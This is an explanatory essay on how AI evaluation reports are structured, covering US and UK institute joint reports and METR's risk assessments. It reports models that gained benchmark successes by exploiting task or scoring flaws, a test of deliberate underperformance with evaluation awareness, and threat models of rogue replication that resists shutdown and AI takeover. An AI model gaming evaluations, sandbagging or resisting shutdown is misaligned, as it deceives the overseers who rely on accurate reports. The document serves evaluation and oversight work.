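# Standardized evaluation report templates and the separation of drafting from expert judgment

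## Evaluation reports, and the difference between a finding and a risk conclusion

An evaluation report describes how someone tested an AI model, what the tests showed and, in some cases, what risk follows. Many cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Many also rely on pre-deployment evaluation, in which the developer gives an evaluator access to a model to test before its public release. The tests include biology exam questions, tasks that require breaking into simulated computer networks, and attempts to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse.

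US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes one such exercise. Staff of the American and British government institutes had access to the model for a limited period, compared it with three other models and gave their findings to Anthropic, its developer, before the release on October 22, 2024. The public report followed four weeks later, on November 19. Other evaluations take place after release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy) by July 27. The institutes' joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23, after the release but before the deadline for publishing the weights.

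### Who tests and who reads

Developers test their own models. A third-party evaluator is an organization that tests a model it did not develop, and it can be a government institute or a private body. The best known private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. That access is voluntary, and as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes, companies can limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them.

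Both government institutes began as an "AI Safety Institute" and have since been renamed. The British one became the AI Security Institute (still AISI) on February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, he wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). The American one has been renamed twice. On June 3, 2025, the commerce secretary announced his plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or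 CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

The office's second name change probably happened between August and October 2026. The Kimi K3 report, last updated on August 12, uses the name CAISI, while a CNA wire report of October 12, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, uses CAISSI. The new name matches the wording of an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency. Older reports keep the older names, so "US AISI", "CAISI" and "CAISSI" all refer to the same office.

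According to NIST, the remit of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023 and addresses its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to governments, industry and the public. METR intends much of its work for a narrower audience and expects it to inform company risk management and government risk tracking (METR, 2025).

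Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and in November the Associated Press found that the center had stopped publishing its research. But the Kimi K3 report appeared on NIST's website in late July, so either the halt began later than Transformer reports or it allowed exceptions.

### Four kinds of document

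The institutes' joint report is the most reserved of the four. It gives test results for one model, area by area, with comparison models and caveats, but does not judge the model's overall danger. In 2024 both institutes got past the safeguards they tested, which were meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from answering harmful requests. They still wrote that the results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks", because a developer may have other measures against misuse.

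METR's model reports go further and may argue from measurements of a model's abilities to conclusions about danger. METR lists fifteen of these reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve produced in partnership with the developer and three without any company's involvement. They concern what a model can do on its own, often expressed as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a step toward judging how far a model poses a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

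That judgment rested partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" of questions from METR. The answers raised METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. A developer assurance is a statement by the developer that the evaluator relies on but has not verified, so a risk conclusion that depends on one is only as reliable as the developer's statement.

In an outside review, the reviewer judges the developer's argument. Anthropic writes periodic risk reports on its own models, and METR has reviewed several. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* first summarizes Anthropic's case that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development is very low, then assesses it: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A badly supported conclusion can still be true, so this assessment does not mean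 that METR found the risk to be high. When METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of the review in May, it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report as well.

The system card is the report a developer publishes on its own model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It can also include results from outside evaluators. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. A reader may therefore find the same test result in both the evaluator's report and the developer's card, and the developer makes the final decision on how the card presents it.

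### Three layers of content

All four documents mix three kinds of statements. A finding is a statement of what a test measured, such as a success rate with its uncertainty. An interpretation connects that measurement to a skill or property of the model. A risk conclusion is a judgment of how likely or severe a harm is, based on findings, other evidence and assumptions.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model solves 12 of 40 hacking exercises. The finding is a success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45% if the 40 are a fair sample of such exercises. The finding also includes how many attempts, how much computation and which tools the model had, and whether its safeguards were on. Anyone with the test records can check all of this.

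Suppose next that a first-year student would manage eleven of the twelve solved exercises, and that the model failed wherever it had to chain several steps together. The evaluator may then write that the model has a beginner's skill at hacking. This statement is the interpretation, and it requires knowing what the exercises demand as well as how many the model solved.

Drawing a conclusion about harm from these results requires a threat model, which is a description of how an AI model could cause a particular harm. It specifies who attacks, with what means, against which defenses, and at what point the AI model's help makes a difference. One expert might conclude that release would add little danger, because anyone able to carry out a serious attack already has better tools. Another could accept the 12 of 40 result and the beginner's rating and still worry, because she expects thousands of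 unskilled attackers to go after small hospitals with poor defenses. Both have read the test correctly, and rerunning the 40 exercises would not settle their disagreement, which is about attackers and hospitals.

The main finding in one passage of the Kimi K3 report is that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, within a set computing budget. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI then draw a risk conclusion, writing that the result "indicates" that the model can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They immediately add that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders had deliberately included.

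One success in ten is weak evidence about reliability (a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%), but it is strong evidence that the model is capable of the attack, which is all the institutes claim. The report does not estimate how many such attacks will follow the release of the weights, or how bad they would be.

Anthropic did take the further step in its pilot risk report of summer 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". Readers can't recompute that conclusion from a log file, so they can only ask what evidence and assumptions support it and who is responsible for it.

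The field's terminology partly reflects the distinction. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" only for a particular test and "assessment" for a broader judgment about whether evidence supports a claim or a risk conclusion. Titles don't reliably follow this usage, though. The Kimi K3 document is titled an assessment but consists almost entirely of evaluations in OpenAI's sense.

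### The proposed division of labor

A report template is a fixed set of sections, tables or questions that every report of a kind must fill. It differs from a reporting checklist, which lists what a report must disclose but leaves the order and style open. A template lets an organization divide the work between a drafter and an assessor. The drafter, who may be junior, writes the methods and results sections from the test records. The expert assessor decides what the findings mean for risk and answers for that conclusion. Less experienced people can thus produce the first layer, leaving the third to scarce experts. Only an organization's own records can show whether it follows this design in practice. The 2024 joint report, for instance, credits the testing to engineers, scientists and subject specialists at both institutes but does not identify who wrote it up.

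Separating drafting from expert judgment appeals to any body with many models to report on and few people qualified to judge them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced agreements with three more developers. The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the ratio closer to one to six and reports that the British staff is more than three times as large. By either estimate, the American center is small for the number of models it has to cover.

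METR's publications suggest a similar pressure on expert time. Nine of its fifteen listed model reports date from 2025 and only two from 2026. Over the same period, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports rose from one to four, according to the dates in METR's *Featured Research* and *Updates*. Reviewing is nearly all third-layer work and is hard to delegate to junior staff. If experts now spend their time on reviews, a template that freed them from writing up test results would be very useful, and it would also make results easier to compare across models.

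The arrangement assumes that a drafter can finish the findings without expert help, but there is reason to doubt this. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted them. A drafter who accurately copied the first number into a results table would have reported about twice the corrected estimate. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, similarly told the Associated Press that an agent can pass a check that it booked a flight correctly despite making a serious mistake along the way, which only shows if someone looks at every step.

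Test conditions raise the same difficulty. In one British test that OpenAI cites, increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. A template can include a field for the budget, but someone still has to recognize that when performance is still rising, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and label it as one.

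The design doesn't assign the middle layer, interpretation, to anyone. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might block its deployment. The model scored 100% on the question-answering versions of the test, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. A drafter could enter both figures as findings, but someone has to interpret whether the second undermines the first before an assessor can use either in a conclusion about risk.

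## The section format of the US and UK institutes' joint reports

The American and British institutes published two joint technical reports in late 2024, and the second reuses so much of the first that both seem to follow a single template. The November report covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which US AISI and UK AISI tested in four domains: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. The December report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers OpenAI's o1 in the same domains except safeguards.

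### The repeated trio

Both reports open with an introduction that contains the disclaimer, followed by a methodology chapter that applies to every test. The chapter has the same six headings in both reports, covering how the pre-deployment evaluation proceeded, which models it included, how the agents worked, how many attempts they had and at what cost, how to read the uncertainty, and which sampling settings the models used. An agent here is a model running in a loop. Software sends the model the task and a record of the steps so far, the model proposes a command, and the software runs it on an isolated computer and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

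The rest of each report is divided by domain, and within each domain by institute. Each institute's part has three sections: methodology, results, and opportunities for future work.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Introduction with disclaimer | The same, plus a subsection on limitations |
| Shared methodology | Six subsections | The same six |
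| Domains, in order | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Cyber, biology, software and AI development |
| Trios of sections | Seven (four American, three British) | Five (three American, two British) |
| Only in this report | Hands-on cyber probing, comparison of public and private cyber tasks, appendix | Expert review of cyber transcripts, free-response biology questions |

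The Sonnet report would have eight trios, one for each institute in each of the four domains, but the British institute did not publish its biology findings. The fixed format makes this omission easy to see. Both reports mention it in identical words and give no reason. The American biology tests used public multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and avoided knowledge of weapons, so perhaps the British tests came closer to dangerous material.

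A likelier explanation for the missing safeguards domain in the o1 report is that, as the institutes note under limitations, their version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for release. Attacks on unfinished safeguards would have revealed little about the public model.

In the Sonnet report, the UK institute's cyber evaluation is divided into methodology, results and future work sections. The methodology section describes 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private, in which the agent must find a hidden string of text in a target system. Expert reviewers rated each challenge's difficulty on a scale that runs up to "well-resourced nation state". According to the results section, the model solved 90% of the 29 "technical non-expert" challenges and 36% of the 14 "apprentice" ones in at least one of ten attempts. In the future work section, the institute acknowledges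 that it tried only one agent design and that most challenges were at the two lowest difficulty levels.

The third heading, "future work", is misleading because much of the text under it consists of caveats about results already given. In the software sections, the UK institute uses it to disclose that agents did not attempt some tasks the intended number of times, and that it may have logged technical faults as failures by the model. Both problems affect the success rates in the previous section, so anyone who copies the results table into a briefing without reading "future work" will miss them.

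### What the second report inherited

Much of the o1 report is text from the Sonnet report with the model's name changed. The domain introductions and the descriptions of the biology questions and the British difficulty scale are nearly identical. This saves writing and helps a reader of one report find things quickly in the other.

The format also carries mistakes from one report to the next. US AISI and UK AISI say they compare o1 with "three similar reference models" but list four. A footnote defends reporting the best of five attempts, although the agents had ten. Both reports state that 13 operating-system challenges overlap with "the 12 Network Operations tasks", which is impossible. The Sonnet report elsewhere counts 22 network tasks.

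The fixed headings also didn't keep the numbers consistent. The o1 report's summary of cyber findings says o1 solved 46% of the apprentice-level challenges, but its results section gives 36%. The web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%. The Sonnet report gives two release dates for Sonnet, October 22 in the introduction and October 10 in the list of models. A drafter with the test records could catch such errors, and a stricter template that used a single record for every appearance of a number would prevent most of them.

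Identical headings do not guarantee identical tests either. Both reports include Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, on which Sonnet's score barely changed, from 13 solved in November (32.5%) to 14 in December (35%). The shift was larger on MLAgentBench, where the agent has to improve a machine-learning program. Sonnet averaged 57% of the best human improvement in November, but in December no comparison model, Sonnet included, averaged more than 49%. Between the two reports, US AISI had raised the message limit from 60 to 100, doubled the attempts to ten and changed the rules for submitting an answer. In December, o1 averaged 48%, within a point of the best model tested under the same conditions, but it would look clearly worse than Sonnet if compared with Sonnet's November score.

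### From the development set to the written report

US AISI and UK AISI describe their work on Sonnet in four steps:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back.
2. They adjusted prompts and environments to remove those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and prepared the report, and in doing so found and corrected a few bugs in the test tasks.

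The separate development set matters because if staff tuned an agent on the same tasks they later used to score it, the score would overstate what it could do on new tasks. The separation was only partial in the British software tests because the development set consisted of held-out variants of some of the test tasks.

The process for o1 took five steps. The early version of the model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. After the first full run, staff went back to the development set, reduced the bugs and ran everything again. The institutes still warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

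The last step matters most for separating drafting from judgment, because it combines reviewing the results with preparing the report and assigns both to "staff". In some runs of the British cyber tests on Sonnet, for example, the agent found the hidden string but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff identified these cases by hand and counted them as successes. After the full run, they also repaired a tool that kept timing out and added the target's hostname to the prompt. A drafter who took the automatic scores as final would have understated the model's ability.

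The American safeguard tests relied on staff judgment even earlier. A language model graded each answer to a harmful request from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). To calibrate this grader, staff scored 50 answers by intuition, without a written rubric. The final grader matched their scores exactly on 32 answers and came within one point on 47. But staff had adjusted the grader to match their scores on those same 50 answers, so agreement on new ones was probably lower. The average scores in the results section therefore depend on what institute staff felt was helpful.

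### The error bars

Both reports show averages with an error bar of one standard error. Staff score each of N tasks, take the standard deviation s of the scores, and divide it by the square root of the number of tasks:

SE = s / √N

Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks. Each task scores 1 or 0 and the mean is 0.5, so every score lies 0.5 from the mean and the standard deviation s is 0.5. Dividing s by √40 gives a standard error of about 0.08. A chart would show 50% with a bar from 42% to 58%. A bar of that length contains the true value about two times in three. For 95% confidence, the bar must be about twice as long, from 34% to 66%.

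In the o1 report, the institutes divide by √(N−1) instead, which changes the result for 40 tasks from 0.079 to 0.080. Probably only the wording changed, because recalculating Sonnet's Cybench error from the per-task scores in the November report gives the published 0.066 only if N−1 is used.

Error bars are wide when a test has few tasks. In their web summary of the Sonnet tests, US AISI and UK AISI list among the key findings that Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level cyber challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model. There were only 14 such challenges, so Sonnet solved five and the comparison model four. The standard error on the higher figure is about 13 percentage points. The summary includes a general warning that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

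The error bars mainly show how a score might have differed with another sample of tasks. US AISI and UK AISI add in the o1 report that the bars do not cover changes in the agent's design. The bars are also a poor guide to the difference between two models that attempted the same tasks. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% and Sonnet 35%, and their bars overlap. The per-task table is more informative because it shows that o1 solved all 14 challenges that Sonnet solved and four more. If the two models were equally able, all four challenges that only one of them solved would still go to the same model one time in eight, so the table is weak evidence that o1 is better, though stronger than the bars suggest.

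### What the disclaimer withholds

The institutes tell readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested a pre-release version in a few domains, with methods that were still changing. In the Sonnet report, they write that assessing the "magnitude and probability" of risk requires further factors that the evaluation did not cover. A risk conclusion states that magnitude and probability, so the format leaves the conclusion to the developer, other agencies or the reader. METR, by contrast, often argues for a risk conclusion in its own reports.

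The institutes keep to this almost throughout. They come closest to breaking it when UK AISI judges that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting answers to malicious questions. This judgment extends the test results to real attackers but does not estimate the resulting harm. In the o1 report, US AISI writes that it remains uncertain how the model's biological capabilities translate into real-world risk, and lists the question under future work.

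Such restraint is reasonable for a government body with a short period of access, because readers could easily mistake a favorable verdict for official approval. But it leaves some expert opinion out of the report. Cyber specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the o1 tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. The methodology section describes this review, but the results section has no heading for the specialists' opinions, only for average success rates, per-task results and the number of messages needed. An organization that wants to leave judgment to its experts and writing to its drafters needs a template with a field for the experts' judgment.

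The disclaimer also rules out using the reports as a reliable comparison of models, although many of the headline findings compare the new model with the "best reference model". US AISI and UK AISI give two main reasons. First, prompts and agents may suit one model better than another. For the Sonnet report, staff deliberately optimized theirs for the new and old versions of Sonnet, because if the new model did not perform much better even with that advantage, it probably added little to what attackers could already do. But small differences in either direction may be arbitrary. Second, every model got the same number of attempts and messages regardless of price, while a real user could spend the savings from a cheaper model on more attempts.

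### Twenty-eight days and thirteen

The institutes published their report on Sonnet 28 days after the model's release. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, and the institutes published their report on it 13 days later. Two intervals are too few to show that the template caused the difference, and they measure the time from release to publication, not the time spent drafting.

The count starts when the developer releases the model, which may be unrelated to when testing ended or writing began. In both cases the institutes had shared findings with the developer before release, so part of the work was already done. The second report was also smaller, with five trios instead of seven. By December the staff had working test environments and had completed one joint exercise, which would have saved time under any format. However, o1 needed a second full run, which would have added time.

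The end date of the count is also uncertain. A later American report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8, 22 days after the Chinese developer released the model, but NIST (2026) released the accompanying summary page on July 17. Those nine days may have gone to clearance or scheduling, yet measuring from the model's release to publication would count them as drafting time. The joint report on Kimi K3 appeared only seven days after that model's release, but it was a preliminary assessment of only cyber capabilities. To find out whether a template saves time, an institute would have to record the hours from the end of testing to a finished draft for comparable reports written with and without one.

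### What the institutes publish now

The American institute's main public evaluation of 2025 covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec. In its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST reported that weaknesses in security and censorship may pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security.

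"May pose a risk" specifies neither likelihood nor severity. The firm conclusion in the announcement came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluators supplied the findings and someone more senior drew the conclusion, but he was not an expert assessor. Tests of three models from one company also cannot establish whether foreign AI in general is dangerous.

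CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, keeps little of the 2024 layout. It opens with its main conclusion, that the model lags the frontier by about eight months. Key findings and capability results come next, followed by the benchmarks, the running conditions, a cost comparison and a mathematical appendix. It has no disclaimer about release and no section on future work. It also states no risk conclusion, since the eight-month lag describes relative ability rather than harm.

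A comparison between models, which the institutes had called unreliable in 2024, is now the headline, and the method had to change to support it. CAISI borrows from the theory of school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

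When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is one half, and it rises toward 1 as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. Fitting this equation to all the results gives each model a single score, on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

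CAISI partly answered the objections of 2024. It controlled the agent software and computing budgets, although identical agent software can suit one model better than another. It also compared costs, and it committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them by their results. To rule out a faulty setup, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. It reported 95% intervals, which are about twice as long as the one-standard-error bars of 2024 would be for the same data.

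The size of the lag also depends on which benchmarks are included. DeepSeek's model came within six points of GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics benchmark. It fell far behind on hacking (32% against 71%), translating software between programming languages (44% against 78%) and abstract reasoning (46% against 79%). CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself chose, the lag would be about two months.

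The GLM-5.2 assessment also begins with its conclusions, in an executive summary. CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable one with openly available weights at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of an Anthropic model from February. The assessment again covers safeguards, which the o1 report did not. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks and to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. NIST cautions that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

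The two institutes published jointly again in July 2026. Their report on Kimi K3 went further than the 2024 reports by drawing a conclusion about attacks on weakly defended company systems.

The new emphasis follows the American institute's instructions. NIST's listed tasks now include assessing American and "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and a report that opens with the gap between two countries' models serves that purpose better than one arranged by domain and institute. The published reports are only part of the output. The agreements with developers that NIST announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, and developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The 2024 layout may still be used in unpublished reports.

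One of the six task groups in NIST's AI consortium will develop standardized templates for documenting datasets, models and evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. FedScoop reports in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that the consortium has not publicly shared records of its meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to judge how soon the work will produce results.

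A second project follows up on the 2024 reports, in which the institutes listed human uplift studies as future work for both biology and cyber. These studies measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it, which would help connect a test score to a real harm. On November 24, 2026, the agency opened a draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

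## How METR's model reports argue from measurements to a risk conclusion

The American and British institutes report test results and leave the judgment of overall danger to others. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, also draws a conclusion about risk. METR judges that models OpenAI develops over the following six months pose a "very low" risk of AI takeover, provided that progress stays on trend. It bases this judgment on the test scores, a forecast, several unverified statements from OpenAI, and its own opinions about how AI agents perform in real work.

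METR signs the report as an organization and does not say who wrote which part. The table therefore shows how a drafter and an assessor could divide such a report, which may not be how METR divided it.

| Part of the report | A drafter could take from records | An assessor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Independence note | Terms of the agreement, dates of access | Whether the developer's review changed any conclusion |
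| Threat models | Definitions from earlier reports | Which harms to cover and which to leave out |
| Time horizon | Scores, fitted curve, interval | Which runs count as cheating, whether the result is credible |
| Developer assurances | OpenAI's answers | Which assumptions need an assurance |
| Extrapolation | The calculation | The growth model, the safety margin, the final bound |
| Risk conclusion | The figures it cites | Everything else |
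| "Ways we could be wrong" | Results of the extra tests | Which errors to look for, whether any would change the conclusion |

### The independence note and the calendar

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says in a footnote that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

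According to an appendix, METR received an early version of the model on November 4, 2025, and sent OpenAI its assurance checklist the next day. It received a second version on November 7 and OpenAI's answers to the most critical questions on November 10. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the final report November 19.

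A full round of these tests normally takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so there was very little time for new runs before OpenAI saw a draft. A drafter can compile such a calendar in minutes, and it shows readers how hurried the work was.

### Which dangers the report covers

METR considers two threat models. In the first, AI systems automate AI research, speeding up researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise cause a very rapid rise in capabilities. In the second, "rogue replication", AI systems acquire the money and computers they need to run independently of humans, and resist attempts to shut them down. METR regards both as precursors of a takeover. If models can do neither, METR thinks the overall risk is probably low, though it grants there may be other paths.

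The report does not cover misuse, weapons, persuasion or the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended). METR also left out sabotage of the developer's own work, which its assessment of GPT-5 had included three months earlier. METR had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and suspected that a convincing assessment would need much closer collaboration with the developer. A template copied from the GPT-5 report would have kept the sabotage heading, and a drafter would have filled it in. Removing the section required someone who understood the weakness of the earlier analysis.

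### The measured time horizon

METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it had paid skilled people to do the same work and recorded how long they took. It then fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t))

σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses for its ability scores, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes.

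GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes. As with the institutes' error bars, comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either score alone, so the gain of 25 minutes may be meaningful even though the interval is more than four and a half hours wide.

Before METR reported its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, it had to discount successes that the model had gained by cheating, as it later did for GPT-5.4. A monitoring program built on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27 as suspicious. METR's staff judged 14 of those, fewer than 4% of all the runs, to be real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimate from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, and the top of the interval from ten hours to six.

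METR says it routinely runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and has several people check the suspicious runs before anyone calculates a time horizon.

### What OpenAI vouched for

To draw a conclusion about risk from the measurement, METR needed information that only OpenAI could provide. A table in the report pairs each assumption with OpenAI's statement, paraphrased below.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance |
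|---|---|
| Training did not give the model a reason to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model is not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | The measured abilities fit the growth in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume |
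| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts the core results and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight covers security-critical functions |
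| The assumptions behind the 20-hour forecast are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR took all these statements on trust, but the format lets readers see which part of the argument fails if one of them is false. For example, if OpenAI had withheld a technique that greatly improves performance, the measured time horizon would be too low, and so would the forecast.

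Two rows are weaker than they look. The assurance about monitoring reasoning names GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The name may be left over from the earlier report, or OpenAI may have given the assurance only for the older model. Anyone who checked each answer against the assumption beside it would have noticed the mismatch. The last row states that OpenAI supplied information but doesn't describe it, so readers have to trust both METR's reading of it and OpenAI's honesty.

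### From 2 hours 42 minutes to a 20-hour bound

Models can cause harm inside a company before their release, so METR wanted to know what OpenAI might build next. It estimated an upper bound in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. For each sample, it projected the time horizon forward at that growth rate. It started the projection 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally before the release.
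3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one sample in forty exceeds.

In a single sample, with a time horizon h and a doubling time of d days, the projection for a date T days ahead is

H(T) = h × 2^((T + 60) / d)

With h at the central estimate of 2.7 hours and a doubling every four months, this gives just under nine hours for mid-April 2026. METR's worst case for April was 13 hours 25 minutes, the 97.5th percentile, which combines a high starting point with fast growth.

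METR then adopted a looser bound of 20 hours because it believed that most ways of doing the calculation within this model would give a lower figure. A drafter could reproduce the figure of 13 hours 25 minutes by rerunning the code, but the 20-hour bound depended on METR's judgment. METR had chosen the 60-day head start before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and says that confidential information later made it more confident in the 20-hour bound. It also warns that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months, and that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

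### Why METR considers 20 hours low-risk

A model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it. METR asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it to do two such projects, writing a program that recommends when and where to stargaze and writing a text-based adventure game. Between them, the two models made five attempts at each project and failed every time, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further.

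METR's argument about automated research depends on how long people spend checking the AI's work. It estimates that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than 10% of the time it would take to write the code. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, work in those areas would therefore speed up less than tenfold. A greater speedup would require agents reliable enough to need almost no checking, but METR expected models in this period to fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks. Rogue replication would be harder still, since the agents would have to keep working while police and fraud investigators tried to stop them.

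METR adds that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks. It cites models that solved hour-long coding problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and its own trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools (*Progress Report*, 2025). The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be a year later.

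The weakest step in the argument is the 20-hour threshold. METR considers this level too low for either danger but does not work out what level would be high enough. A critic might accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that a thousand unreliable agents working in parallel could do the job of a few reliable ones.

### "Ways we could be wrong"

Under this heading, METR considers four possible sources of error: other agent software might have improved the model's performance, faulty tasks might have lowered its score, METR might have been too strict about cheating, and the model might have underperformed on purpose.

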